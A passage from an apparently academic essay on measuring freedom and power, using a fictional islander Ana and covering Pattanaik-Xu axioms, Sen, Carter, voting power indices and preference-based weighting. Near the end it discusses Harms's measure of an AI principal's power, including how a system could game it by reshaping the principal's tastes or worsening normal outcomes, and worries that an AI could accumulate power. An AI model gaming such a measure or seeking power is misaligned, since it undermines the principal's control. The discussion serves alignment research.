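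Lukes and Haglund reply that this is power. Businesses constrain politicians just by deciding where to invest, even if they are not trying to influence anyone. Countries with similar economies have also given business different amounts of power, which suggests that politics is responsible, not luck. Lukes and Haglund add that not acting can be a use of power, as when the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto protocol on climate change. Dowding's *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (2003) defends the idea of systematic luck and argues that his definitions produce fewer anomalies than Barry's.

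The same dispute could arise at Ana's harbour. Suppose the richest boat owner always gets the best mooring because the harbour master is afraid of him. He never has to ask, so his luck is 1 and his decisiveness is 0, yet he clearly has some power over where he moors. Barry's test of opposition gives a better answer, since the owner could have a difficult harbour master dismissed. But to apply the test, we have to work out what would happen if the harbour master had different wishes, as well as what would happen if the owner tried to get the mooring.

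It seems best not to subtract luck from C(s,g) when the question is how open a goal is to someone. A door that other people always hold open for Ana is still open to her. To know how much depends on what she does, we also need her decisiveness. The boat owner example shows that the two figures together can still miss something, because they reflect only what other people want now.

### Goals that admit degrees

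Ana either reaches the next island or doesn't, but a shop can do more or less well. To give partial credit for a late arrival, as described earlier, we only have to compare different results of the same voyage. To combine her scores for different goals, we have to compare the results of a voyage with the results of a shop.

Suppose the village could give Ana either a grant or a new boat. She might try either to earn as much as she can from a shop or to visit as many islands as she can. The table shows how well she would do at each goal.

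| Gift | Shop income per year, if that were her goal | Islands visited per year, if that were her goal |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | 6,000 coins | 2 |
| New boat | 4,000 coins | 5 |

If we count income in thousands of coins and add the two scores, the boat scores 9 and the grant scores 8. If we count income in units of 500 coins, the boat scores 13 and the grant scores 14, even though Ana's prospects are the same.

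We could try to fix this by scoring each goal from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. If the most anyone could earn is 8,000 coins and there are ten islands, the boat scores higher than the grant, 1.00 to 0.95. But if we then learn that nobody could earn more than 6,000 coins, the grant scores higher, 1.20 to 1.17. It is hard to see why this news should matter to Ana, since she would have earned 6,000 at most anyway.

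Heitzig and Potham avoid arbitrary units by using only goals that a person either reaches or doesn't, so every score has a natural range from 0 to 1. They point out that utilities, the numbers economists use to represent how much people value things, have no such range. The same preferences fit many different sets of numbers, and someone with unlimited utility could dominate any total.

This gives the scores a common scale, but we still have to turn "earn as much as possible" into goals that Ana can either reach or miss. If the goals are to earn 5,000 coins and visit two islands, she can achieve either with the grant, but only the second with the boat. If they are 4,000 coins and three islands, she can achieve either with the boat, but only the first with the grant.

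We could include every threshold instead of picking one, but the choice of units would then affect the result by determining how many goals we include. With one goal for each thousand coins and one for each island, the grant puts eight goals within her reach and the boat puts nine. With a goal for every 500 coins instead, the grant is ahead again, by 14 to 13. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the general problem that a measure can become distorted when some goals come in many more variations than others.

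### Goals that take shape in the pursuit

So far we have assumed that someone can write down what counts as success before Ana starts. This is doubtful for goals such as "run a good shop" or "be a good parent", because people work out much of what these mean by pursuing them.

In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), the philosopher Henry Richardson argues that we can reason about what to aim at as well as how to achieve it. Much of this reasoning consists of *specifying* our ends, or adding details about what, when, how or for whom. Whatever satisfies the more detailed end should also satisfy the original.

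Suppose Ana opens a shop and half the village cannot pay in the first winter. She might decide that a good shop gives people credit. If summer visitors had come first, she might have decided that a good shop sells things that people will cross the water to buy. Both are reasonable ways to specify her original goal, and perhaps nothing about her today determines which one she would adopt.

We may still be able to give a range. Any shop she could reasonably call good would have to stay in business. Suppose that if she set out to run a good shop, it would have a 0.5 chance of surviving and a 0.2 chance of meeting every standard she might reasonably adopt. Then her chance of meeting the standard she actually adopted would be between 0.2 and 0.5.

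To get a single figure, we could count the shop as good if Ana thinks it is after running it for three years. This is a history goal, and its certificate time is the end of the third year. But she might come to think well of a bad shop because it was the only one she could manage. Someone could also raise her score by lowering her standards.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a harder kind of case, in which someone is trying to acquire a value that she does not yet fully have. Such an aspirant might take a music class to learn to love classical music, knowing that she cannot yet hear what is good about it. Becoming a parent can also involve aspiration. Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value she thinks she already understands.

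Ana has no children. She could say that a good parent is patient, provides meals and helps with schoolwork. But a good parent responds to a particular child, and Ana's child doesn't exist. She would also expect raising a child to change her idea of what matters. We could stipulate that she succeeds if the child is healthy and can read at eighteen, and we might estimate her chance at 0.9. A health service could use that figure. But meeting this condition is different from being a good parent, because a neglectful parent might meet it with the help of a good school, and a devoted parent of a sick child might not.

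Heitzig and Potham have a possible reply, because they want to measure people's capability to bring about any conditions they might desire. If the goal family contained every set of states, it would include the set that matches whatever Ana would eventually call a good shop, and we would not need to know which set that was. In practice, any usable family leaves out most sets, since even twenty states can form more than a million sets.

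The reply also has a problem in principle. For each set, C(s,g) measures how well Ana would do if she aimed at exactly those states from the first day, which would make her ambitious in Callard's sense. An Ana who only wanted to run a good shop, and learned from her customers what that involved, would act differently. Ana might have a 0.4 chance of creating a shop that gives credit if she planned it from the start, but a 0.2 chance of discovering that she wanted one and then succeeding. The problem is worse for parenthood, because someone who fixes on an exact result before the child is born and never reconsiders it probably won't be a good parent.

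For the shop, then, we can report a range, or separate scores for the different things that "good" might come to mean. For parenthood, we can perhaps score things that almost any good parent would need, such as a home, enough money, and time to spend with a child. From those scores we could judge whether Ana is in a position to start, but not how well she would do.

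## Counting options without asking what anyone wants

It is hard to say what would count as a good shop, so we might try to measure Ana's freedom without mentioning goals. Her *opportunity set* contains the options open to her, whether or not she wants them. If we could tell which of two opportunity sets offers more freedom, we would not need a policy π(s,g) or a standard of success.

One simple way to compare sets of options is by the best option in each, judged by the person's own preferences. Foster's survey *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing* calls this the indirect utility relation. Ana's best option is to stay in the village, so by this test she would lose nothing if the harbour master burned every boat. Anyone who thinks she would lose some freedom needs another measure.

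### Three axioms that lead to a count

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking these sets:

- *No choice*: any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom.
- *Monotonicity*: a set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank against each other.

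They proved that only one ranking satisfies all three. Under that ranking, a set with more options always offers more freedom, and sets of equal size offer the same amount.

To see why, suppose the options are a sail, a swim, a walk and a nap. By the no-choice axiom, {sail} ties with {walk}, so adding a swim to both means that {sail, swim} ties with {walk, swim}. Likewise, {swim} ties with {nap}, so adding a walk to both means that {walk, swim} ties with {walk, nap}. Therefore {sail, swim} ties with {walk, nap}, although the two sets have no options in common. By monotonicity, {sail, swim} beats {sail}. Adding a walk to both means that {sail, swim, walk} beats {sail, walk}, and therefore beats every other pair. The same steps work for sets of any finite size.

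Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle" and did not recommend it. Van Hees (2004) explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they regarded their theorem as a sort of impossibility result. If counting is too crude, at least one of the axioms must be wrong.

### Terrible options and excellent ones

Amartya Sen objected to measuring freedom by counting options, because three terrible options are not as good as three excellent ones. By that measure, Ana is equally free whether she can choose only between three ways of losing her home or between a shop, a new boat and a year of travel.

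Sen used a smaller example against the no-choice axiom. Suppose he wants to walk home from the office. In one case he is allowed only to hop home on one leg, and in the other he is allowed only to walk. He has one option in each case, but he thought it absurd to say that he has as much effective freedom when he can only hop as when he can only walk. The example also counts against monotonicity, because someone already allowed to walk gains very little from being allowed to hop as well.

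The objection is convincing if we want to know how much good Ana's options do her. But if we rate options by her present tastes, the crossing counts for little because she doesn't want to go, and we again face Berlin's worry about people who free themselves by changing their desires. Some theorists therefore replace her preferences with those a reasonable person might have.

Van Hees accepts that preferences affect the value of freedom but denies that we need them to define freedom. On this view, Ana can have the same amount of choice in both cases, although it is worth far more to her in one. The philosopher Ian Carter (2004) suggests that part of the dispute comes from treating freedom and freedom of choice as the same thing. For example, if only one path out of the village is open, Ana has no choice of paths, but she is still free to take that one.

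This seems a good reply to Sen if we only want to measure how much freedom someone has. It helps less in deciding which set of options to give Ana, because the set that offers more freedom might consist entirely of options nobody would take.

### One option or two?

Pattanaik and Xu themselves blamed independence. In their example, {train} ties with {blue car}, since each set has one option. If we add a red car to both, independence implies that {train, red car} ties with {blue car, red car}. But a train and a car surely offer more choice than two cars that differ only in colour.

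Counting options also requires a rule for telling them apart. Suppose a red train and a blue train leave at the same time and stop at the same stations. If the colour makes them two options, then perhaps a window seat and an aisle seat on the red train are separate options too. We can divide any option this way, so without a rule the count could be almost any number.

Calling the trains one option because passengers do not care about the colour relies on what people want, which counting was supposed to avoid. Van Hees shows that counting is not neutral here either. Suppose we amend independence so that an added option matters more when it is less like the options already in the set. Counting then satisfies the amended axiom only if every option is equally different from every other.

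### Measuring the physical extent of action

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Carter measures the physical extent of the actions open to a person, without asking what she cares about. Roughly, we divide space and time into small, equal units and count those she could occupy or fill with objects that she moves. The red and blue trains would carry Ana through almost the same places at the same times, so the second train adds almost nothing to the count. A boat going the other way would add a great deal because it would take her through different places.

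Carter also considers which actions a person can do together. At noon, Ana can take her boat to the reef or to the next island, but not to both, so adding up the two trips would overstate her freedom.

This approach assumes that physically larger differences matter more to how free someone is, whatever the actions mean to her. It therefore gives more weight to being able to move a wardrobe than to being able to say "no" instead of "yes" at a wedding, because moving the wardrobe involves more movement. A defender could reply that the wedding answer also affects where the couple can live and what they can do for decades, so its total physical effects are large. Counting those effects helps with the wedding example, but it makes measurement much harder because we have to trace the consequences of every action.

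Charles Taylor raised a related problem in 1979 by comparing Britain with communist Albania. Albania had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Traffic lights in London stop people many times a day, and few people worship in public that often, so Albania might rank as the freer country on a simple count of restricted acts. Taylor concluded that we have to consider how much different freedoms matter.

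Carter's approach assumes that freedom has *non-specific value*, meaning that people can value being free as such, not just being free to do particular things. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, supports this by quoting Isaiah Berlin's remark that a man struggling against his chains need not know how he will use his freedom. But someone can accept this and still think that religious freedom matters more than freedom from traffic lights. Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, argues for a measure of overall freedom that combines quantity with evaluation.

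Carter also needs counterfactuals. As Braham points out, Carter's total depends on the probability that nobody would prevent each action, and he takes those probabilities as given. If the harbour master would lock Ana's boat on one day in ten, the probability that nobody would prevent her from sailing is 0.9. We cannot get that figure from a list of her options, because it depends on what he would do if she tried to leave.

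### Measuring how different the options are

Another solution is to measure the diversity of the options. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups, which would put the two trains together. But similarity comes in degrees, and Van Hees points out that a red bus is much more like a blue train than red wine is. If we class all three as dissimilar, then by this measure {blue train, red bus} offers as much freedom as {blue train, red wine}.

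Other theorists measure freedom by how far apart the most different options are. Van Hees objects that, by this measure, a country permitting only the most extreme left-wing and right-wing opinions would have as much free speech as one permitting those and everything in between. Worse, a country that banned only extreme right-wing opinions would have less free speech than one that allowed only the two extremes.

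His own attempts to make independence sensitive to these differences run into contradictions. Suppose Ana might be allowed trips of one, two, three or four days, and we measure how different a new trip is from a set by comparing it with the most similar trip already there. The sets {1} and {4} tie. A three-day trip differs more from a one-day trip than from a four-day one, so adding it to both sets ranks {1, 3} above {3, 4}. If we then add a two-day trip to both, the most similar trip in each set differs from it by one day, so the order stays the same and {1, 2, 3} ranks above {2, 3, 4}. But if we add the two-day trip first and the three-day trip second, the same reasoning ranks {2, 3, 4} above {1, 2, 3}.

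Comparing the new trip with the least similar one also leads to a contradiction. Both methods compare the new trip with only one option in the set.

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe avoid this in their theory of diversity, published in 2002, by looking at the attributes of options. Each attribute has a weight, and a set's diversity is the total weight of all the attributes that at least one of its options has. Suppose "train" and "car" each have a weight of 1, and "red" and "blue" each have a weight of 0.1. Then:

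- {red train, blue train} scores 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.
- {red train, red car} scores 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1.

The blue train adds only 0.1 to a set that already contains the red one, because the set already has the attribute "train". Every set gets a single score, so the order in which we add the options doesn't affect it.

However, someone has to list the attributes and choose their weights. If each colour had a weight of 1, both sets would score 3. We cannot learn from the trains and cars themselves that colour should have a tenth of the weight of vehicle type. The natural reason for giving colour less weight is that people seldom choose a journey for the colour of the train, but this again relies on what people want.

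### Counting the votes of other people

Voting bodies are easier because their rules specify the options. If each member can vote only yes or no, we do not need to decide whether voting yes in red ink is a separate option. We can also say precisely what a member's vote would change.

The best-known measures of this kind include the Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, and which Lionel Penrose had anticipated in 1946. A voter is *decisive* if changing her vote would change the result while everyone else's vote stayed the same. To calculate her index, we list every combination of the other people's votes and find the fraction in which she is decisive. With n voters there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such combinations, so

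Banzhaf index = number of combinations in which she is decisive ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose a ferry company has 100 shares. The richest boat owner holds 50, Ana's aunt holds 49 and Ana holds 1. A motion needs 51 to pass. For each shareholder, the other two can vote in four ways.

| Shareholder | When the shareholder is decisive | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Boat owner (50 shares) | The aunt votes yes, Ana votes yes, or both do | 3/4 |
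| Aunt (49 shares) | The owner votes yes and Ana votes no | 1/4 |
| Ana (1 share) | The owner votes yes and the aunt votes no | 1/4 |

The aunt has no more power than Ana, despite having 49 times as many shares. Either of them can take the owner past 50, and without him they have only 50 between them. Felsenthal and Machover report that Luther Martin, a delegate to the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787, exposed the fallacy of equating a bloc's voting power with its size.

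The index is a counterfactual measure, but it leaves out how people are likely to vote. Counting every combination equally amounts to assuming that each of the others tosses a coin. How often Ana would be decisive depends on how the owner and the aunt tend to vote, which is luck in Dowding's sense. If they always disagreed, she would be decisive whenever the owner voted yes, which would be half the time if he was equally likely to vote either way. If they always agreed, she would never be decisive.

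"Treating every case alike" is also ambiguous. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices in the European Union*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) object that when we give equal weight to all possible states of the world, the results depend heavily on how we divide those states up. Suppose we give equal weight to each possible *number* of yes votes from the other two shareholders. Exactly one of them then votes yes with probability 1/3, and half the time it is the owner, so Ana is decisive with probability 1/6. By the same method, the aunt gets 1/6 and the owner gets 2/3. These are the values of the Shapley-Shubik index, the other leading measure of voting power. So the problem of the two trains returns when we count combinations of votes, although it did not arise for the votes themselves.

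### Whether the voter's preferences belong in the index

Garrett and Tsebelis, in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999), also complained that such indices ignore what the participants want, or include it in ways that give unstable results. An example from Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén, with the same winning coalitions as the ferry company, shows why this might matter.

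Suppose the boat owner offers the aunt a tiny share of the profits in return for her vote, and will go to Ana if the aunt refuses. The aunt would rather have a little than nothing, so she accepts, and Ana would have done the same. If neither can credibly promise the other that she will hold out for more, the owner gets nearly everything. Napel and Widgrén concluded that people in Ana and her aunt's position are more or less powerless, although each has a Banzhaf index of 1/4.

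Braham and Holler (2005) reject this conclusion in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, which is also a chapter of Braham's *Essays*. They define power as the ability to affect outcomes, and argue that a measure of someone's power must not refer to that person's own preferences. In game theory, a *game form* consists of the players, the actions open to each, and the outcome that each combination of actions produces. Adding the players' preferences turns it into a *game*. Braham and Holler hold that a player's power depends only on the game form.

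They mainly argue that being unwilling to do something does not make a person unable to do it. They imagine Robinson Crusoe with a laptop on which he can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He dislikes Wagner, so he always reads, but it would be absurd to say he can't watch the opera. They also compare power with solubility. Salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and the US Congress has the power to override a presidential veto even if the president never vetoes anything.

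They treat phobias differently. If Crusoe has such a horror of Wagner that he could never choose the opera, they remove it from his list of actions. A Crusoe who merely finds Wagner boring has a longer list, so he is more powerful.

Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that a person's preferences can change what other people do, and therefore what that person can achieve. On a first date, for example, whether a man has the option of a drink at the woman's flat depends partly on what she thinks he wants. Similarly, what Muammar Gaddafi could buy with Libya's oil money depended on why other governments thought he wanted imported chemicals.

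Napel and Widgrén add that a measure of power has to deal with degrees. Just as some salts are more soluble than others, a voter can be decisive in likely situations or in far-fetched ones. Where people act strategically, Napel and Widgrén would give more weight to the likelier situations and none to those that strategic behaviour rules out.

Finally, they deny that there is a sharp line between phobia and dislike. One person takes the stairs because she is terrified of lifts, and another because she likes exercise. Braham and Holler would have to remove the lift from the first person's options but not from the second's, although there are people at every point between these two cases.

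The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Napel and Widgrén accept that a voter's preferences can be left out when they have almost no effect on other people's behaviour, as in a general election. They also deny that liking the outcomes more makes a person more powerful, and they think critics have wrongly attributed this idea to all preference-based indices. Braham gives a good reason to distinguish satisfaction from power. A slave whose wishes always matched his master's would always get what he wanted, but he might have no power.

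### A voter who would never use her decisive vote

Suppose Ana would never vote against her aunt. Her share is decisive only when the owner votes yes and her aunt votes no. In that case she will always vote no too, so she will never use her share to pass a motion.

If the shareholders vote in secret and nobody takes Ana's loyalty into account, her index should stay at 1/4. She could vote yes, and the motion would pass if she did. Both sides can agree about this case, since nobody is responding to her preferences.

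But suppose everyone knows about her loyalty. The owner no longer proposes anything her aunt opposes, so Ana is never decisive. Braham and Holler would still give her 1/4. If we weight each situation by how likely it is, given what Ana wants, her power is 0.

For a measure of unpursued goals, 0 is the wrong answer. If Ana wanted the ferry to run on Sundays and her aunt opposed it, Ana would only need to tell the owner, assuming he liked the idea. He would propose it, and it would pass with 51 shares. Loyalty keeps her from doing this, just as contentment keeps her from sailing to the next island. Napel and Widgrén's *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004) offers a way to avoid the 0 by averaging over the preferences people might have, so that Ana's actual loyalty is only one possibility among many.

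On the other hand, 1/4 can be too high. Suppose the aunt lent Ana the share and would take it back if she heard that Ana meant to vote with the owner. Ana would then lose her vote before she could use it, and her attainment capability for Sunday ferries would be 0. Braham and Holler could add the aunt's right to reclaim the share to the game form. But whether she would use it depends on her preferences, and they explicitly leave aside how other people's preferences affect a player's power.

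We can therefore accept the best argument on each side. Ana's actual preferences should not by themselves lower her score, but we should account for how other people would respond if her preferences were different. We treated the harbour master the same way.

Napel and Widgrén are also right about phobias. Suppose the aunt could not reclaim the share, but Ana, even if she wanted the Sunday ferry, would usually lose her nerve when she had to raise her hand against her aunt. Braham and Holler have to either include voting yes in her list of actions, which makes her index 1/4, or leave it out, which makes it 0. A goal-conditioned policy can instead include a one-in-five chance that she manages to raise her hand. She would then change the result in 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20 of cases, and her score would rise gradually if she became braver.

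## Weighting goals by likelihood, reasonableness or simplicity

Napel and Widgrén's average over the preferences Ana might have needs a weight for each preference. If w(g) is the weight of goal g and the weights add up to 1, her overall score is the sum of w(g) × C(s,g) over the goal family. The figure of 0.6 for staying, the shop and the crossing used equal weights of one third, so the crossing, which Ana has never considered, counted as much as the life she has chosen.

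### How likely she is to want it

We could instead weight each goal by the probability that Ana will come to have it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one later. If Ana knew what she would want next summer, she would value a set only as much as its best option. But Kreps allowed for people who prefer two sets combined to either one alone.

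He proved that such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes, given two main conditions. She must never prefer a set to one that contains it. And if adding some options to a set is worth nothing to her, adding them must still be worth nothing after the set has grown. The value of a set is then the sum, over all the tastes she might have, of the value of the best option in the set according to each taste.

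Suppose Ana has these expectations about next summer:

| Her taste next summer | Probability | Value of staying | Value of sailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| Restless | 0.1 | 2 | 8 |

If she can only stay, her prospects are worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. If she can also sail, they are worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. So keeping the boat is worth 0.6 to her, although she will probably never use it.

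In 1995, Kenneth Arrow proposed measuring freedom with a model of this kind. In his measure, a set of options offers more freedom the better it would serve the person on average, across the preferences she might turn out to have. This answers Sen's objection to counting, because three terrible options score badly whatever Ana comes to want. An option she does not want today still counts if she might want it later.

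Some comparisons need no probabilities or other weights. In *Notes on Effective Freedom*, Foster (2010) compares sets of options across a collection of possible preferences, and one set ranks at least as high as another if it does at least as well for every preference in the collection. Burning Ana's boat leaves her worse off for one goal and better off for none, so it makes her worse off overall. But choosing between a grant and a new boat does require weights, because the grant is better for the shop and the boat is better for visiting islands.

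These weights are hard to infer from people's choices. Ana's decision to keep the boat would make just as much sense if she had a 0.2 chance of being restless and half as much at stake when she was. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard models in Kreps's tradition therefore cannot separate tastes from beliefs. He addresses this by letting the choice between sets vary with circumstances that an observer can see.

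Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, add data about what people later pick from the set. If people correctly anticipate their own choices, the two kinds of data determine both the probabilities and the amounts at stake. If Ana kept the boat and sailed in one summer out of ten, her choices would reveal a probability of 0.1. But Ana never sails, so her later choices would suggest a probability of 0. Ahn and Sarver also describe people who overlook a taste they later turn out to have, like someone who sells her boat in spring and regrets it in June. Observing her choices would eventually correct that mistake, but it can't supply a weight for a goal that someone never adopts.

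Ana may also keep the boat for reasons unrelated to what she expects to want. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* distinguishes uncertainty about future preferences from an intrinsic preference for freedom of choice. Either could make someone keep options she does not expect to use. If Ana values being able to leave for its own sake, the weight on sailing reflects how much that matters to her and could be far above 0.01.

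### Becoming freer by wanting less

Suppose we did know the probabilities, and Ana had a 0.9 chance of wanting to stay, 0.09 of wanting the shop and 0.01 of wanting to sail. Her score would be

0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.948.

Suppose her neighbours persuade her that village life is the only life worth having, so that she is certain to want to stay. Her score rises to 1, though she has gained no new resources or skills. If the harbour master burned her boat instead, her score would fall by only 0.003. A travel book that changed the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would lower it much further, to 0.71.

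Berlin opposed the view that a person is free if nothing stops him from doing what he wants. *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (Pettit, 2011) traces this view to Thomas Hobbes, who held that a locked tennis court does not hinder a man until he wants to play. On this view, a prisoner could free himself by coming to like his cell. Berlin found this absurd and concluded that freedom depends on all of a person's options being open, including those he has no wish to take.

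Pettit accepts this argument and gives a parallel one. If a prisoner can't free himself by adapting to his cell, he surely can't do it by flattering the warder into leaving the door unlocked, because he can go where he likes only as long as the warder lets him. Pettit infers that a free person's options must not depend on anyone's goodwill, which is a stronger condition than Berlin's. Suppose Ana takes the harbour master a mackerel every Friday and he therefore leaves the boat alone. Her chance of crossing rises from 0 to 0.3, but Pettit would say she is still not free to go.

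Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply to arguments of this kind that the probability of interference already accounts for them. A harbour master whose mood may change might still lock the boat, and the probability that he will lowers Ana's score. Pettit thinks the probability is irrelevant if the harbour master can interfere whenever he pleases. A measure built from C(s,g) follows Carter and Kramer, although we can bring it closer to Pettit's view by averaging over the moods the harbour master might have, as Heitzig and Potham do with other people's goals.

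Adaptation changes the weights rather than the scores, which are what flattery changes, so we can deal with it separately by fixing the weights at some date. With the old weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, persuading Ana to stay leaves her score at 0.948, but burning the boat still lowers it by only 0.003. We could use the weights from when she was ten and might have become almost anything, but then we would have to explain why we chose ten and not fifteen, and her parents may already have talked her out of sailing by then.

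Heitzig and Potham mention a middle course, in which an AI system starts out ignorant of people's goals and gradually learns about them. It would replace the equal weights with its current estimate of how likely each goal is, and it could also unlearn at a chosen rate. Such a system would be more useful to Ana, who wants neither a shop nor a boat, because it would stop spending effort on them. But as it learned, her average would rise from 0.6 towards 0.948 while her situation stayed the same. Weighting by likelihood is good for predicting how often Ana will be disappointed but poor for measuring what is open to her, because it gives little weight to goals she is unlikely to pursue.

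### What a reasonable person might want

A different approach is to ask which goals a reasonable person might have in Ana's position. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested this in "Evaluating Choice" (1982). On their view, an extra option adds to someone's choice if a reasonable person might want to take it. Ana's own tastes do not matter, so persuading her to love the village has no effect on her score.

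Pattanaik and Xu took up the idea in "On Preference and Freedom" (1998), eight years after their theorem about counting. They start with the preference orderings that a reasonable person could have. One of the rules they study counts only the options that at least one of those orderings ranks highest among those available.

This rule deals with half of Sen's complaint about hopping home. If no reasonable person would hop when she could walk, {walk, hop} counts as one option, the same as {walk}. But {hop} also counts as one, because hopping is the best option when it is the only one. The rule can also give three terrible options the same count as three excellent ones. If reasonable people could disagree about which of three ways of losing a home is least bad, each is somebody's best, and the count is three.

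Attainment capability avoids this problem because it scores the goals a reasonable person might have, and losing her home is not one of them. We could give every reasonable goal the same weight and every other goal none, which would be a large improvement on weighting goals by likelihood. If staying, the shop and the crossing are all reasonable goals, Ana's score is 0.6, and it drops to 0.5 if the harbour master burns her boat.

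But someone has to decide what is reasonable. Suppose the village elders think that no sensible woman would want to go to sea. By their standard, only staying and the shop count as goals, and Ana scores 0.75 whether or not she has a boat. They could ban women from sailing and truthfully report that their measure showed no loss of freedom. The Albanian government that banned religion could have made the same claim about worship. Such a standard poses the greatest risk to people with unusual goals, who are also the most likely to need protection from their neighbours.

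We might try to avoid relying on the elders' opinions by counting a goal as reasonable if, say, at least one islander in a hundred has it. Sugden's "The Metric of Opportunity" (1998) again judges opportunities by a range of preferences that people might have, and population data are one natural source for such a range. Heitzig and Potham suggest that language models, which encode a great deal about what people generally want, could help list possible goals. Training such models mostly requires statistics about human goals rather than data about any particular person's goals, and Heitzig and Potham expect this to reduce the risks from misaligned models of what people want.

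Weighting goals by how common they are would stop Ana's neighbours from changing the measure by persuading her alone, but they could still change it by persuading everyone. If 30 of 1,000 islanders want to sail, the crossing counts. If the school then teaches a generation of children that the sea is wicked and the number falls to 5, the crossing stops counting, and the ban again has no effect on the measure. A larger population would be harder to persuade, but we would have to choose which population to use, since Ana belongs to several with different goals, such as fishermen, women, islanders and human beings.

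The alternative is to say openly that "reasonable" expresses a judgement about which goals deserve respect. This brings values into the measure, and whether that defeats its purpose depends on which values it was meant to avoid. *Preferences versus Opportunities* cites Sugden among economists who favour opportunity as a standard whether or not people's choices reveal consistent and stable preferences. For that purpose, the measure only has to leave out Ana's own changeable preferences, and a list of reasonable goals does that. But the list won't produce a measure that the elders and their opponents can both accept, because they disagree about which goals belong on it.

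A very lenient standard would count any goal that at least one person could see some point in. The elders would find it hard to exclude sailing under that rule. But the list of goals would be very long, and most would be like collecting only left-handed gloves. With equal weights, these would together outweigh the few goals that most people care about, so we would again want some goals to count for more than others.

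### Harms's measure and simple values

Max Harms, Potham's co-author on *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, tried in 2024 to find weights that nobody's opinions or persuasion could change. He wanted to measure how much power an AI system leaves its *principal*, the person it answers to. In outline, his formula is

power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

where:

- x is the principal's environment, which includes her upbringing and whatever the AI system does.
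- v is a possible set of values, written as a function that gives each outcome a number. v′ is another. Both come at random from a distribution Q.
- a is what someone with values v would do in x, and a′ is what someone with values v′ would do.
- d is the outcome of a, and d′ is the outcome of a′. To find either outcome, we suppose that the principal's underlying values are v′.
- P, which the short form above leaves out, is the best available account of how the world works. It supplies the chances of each action and outcome.
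- E is the expected value, taken over all these random draws.

The first term is how well things turn out, according to v, if the principal acts on v. The second is how well they turn out, still according to v, if she acts on unrelated values. The difference shows how much her actions shape the outcome.

Harms illustrates this with a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the other foods 5 per cent of the time. Her careless servants bring what she ordered only 70 per cent of the time and each of the other foods 15 per cent of the time. Her dinner has an expected value of 44.5. If she ordered according to random values, each food would be equally likely, and the expected value would be 13.3. The difference, about 31, is her power with these particular values. The full measure would be the average over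 all the values in Q.

With perfect servants, the figure rises to about 57. If the servants instead ignore her orders and bring whatever her face shows she would like best, she gets pizza every night, but her power is 0 because her orders make no difference. Barry would call her lucky. The formula gives 0 because her underlying values are v′ in both terms, so servants who respond only to her face bring the same food whatever she orders.

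Harms chose a Q that gives simpler values a higher probability. He decided against using the system's beliefs about the principal's actual values because, if the system were certain what Alice wanted, v′ would always equal v. The two terms would then be equal, and by this measure she would have no power, however faithfully her servants obeyed.

A system could also increase Alice's score by making her less predictable. Suppose she always orders her favourite food and always gets it. If v′ favours pizza with probability 0.9 and each other food with probability 0.05, the second term is 70 and her power is 80 − 70 = 10. If the system changed her tastes so that each food was equally likely to be her favourite, the second term would fall to 13.3 and her power would rise to about 67. This is the opposite of Ana's case, where weighting by likelihood rewarded her neighbours for narrowing her wants.

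Neither trick works if Q is fixed. Harms calls simplicity a "somewhat arbitrary" way to fix Q, because what matters is that someone specifies the distribution in advance. In the food example, he treats every whole number from −100 to 100 as equally likely for each food. An infinite list of value functions needs unequal probabilities, because equal ones could not add up to 1.

A year later, Harms withdrew the formula because of a different fault. The second term is subtracted, so a system scores higher by making d′ worse. But d′ is the outcome when the principal's action matches her values, as it normally does. The system could therefore get a high score by obeying in the odd hypothetical case where her action and values differ, and making the world terrible in the normal case. No reader of the original proposal seems to have noticed this.

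The obvious fix is to drop the second term, but then Q matters even more. If an order were ambiguous, the system would lean towards whatever simple values generally favour. Harms worried that most simple values might favour an AI system accumulating power, and that the system would therefore do so until someone clarified the order.

### Simple in which language?

A goal is simple if it has a short description, but the length of a description depends on the language. Nelson Goodman's word "grue" is an example. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. To us, "grue" looks like a contrived mixture of green and blue. But people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the colours, would find green contrived, because they would define it as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

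The same trick works for goals. Say that Ana is "vilish" if she is in the village before New Year or on the neighbouring island after it, and "islish" if she is on the island before New Year or in the village after it. Staying in the village is a simple goal in English, but in a language with these two words it means being vilish until New Year and islish from then on. A simple goal in that language is to be vilish throughout, which in English means being in the village until New Year and on the island from then on.

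The choice of language can change Ana's score. The usual formula halves a goal's weight for each extra bit, or binary digit, in its shortest description. Here are two codes for her three goals:

| Code | Staying | Shop | Crossing | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
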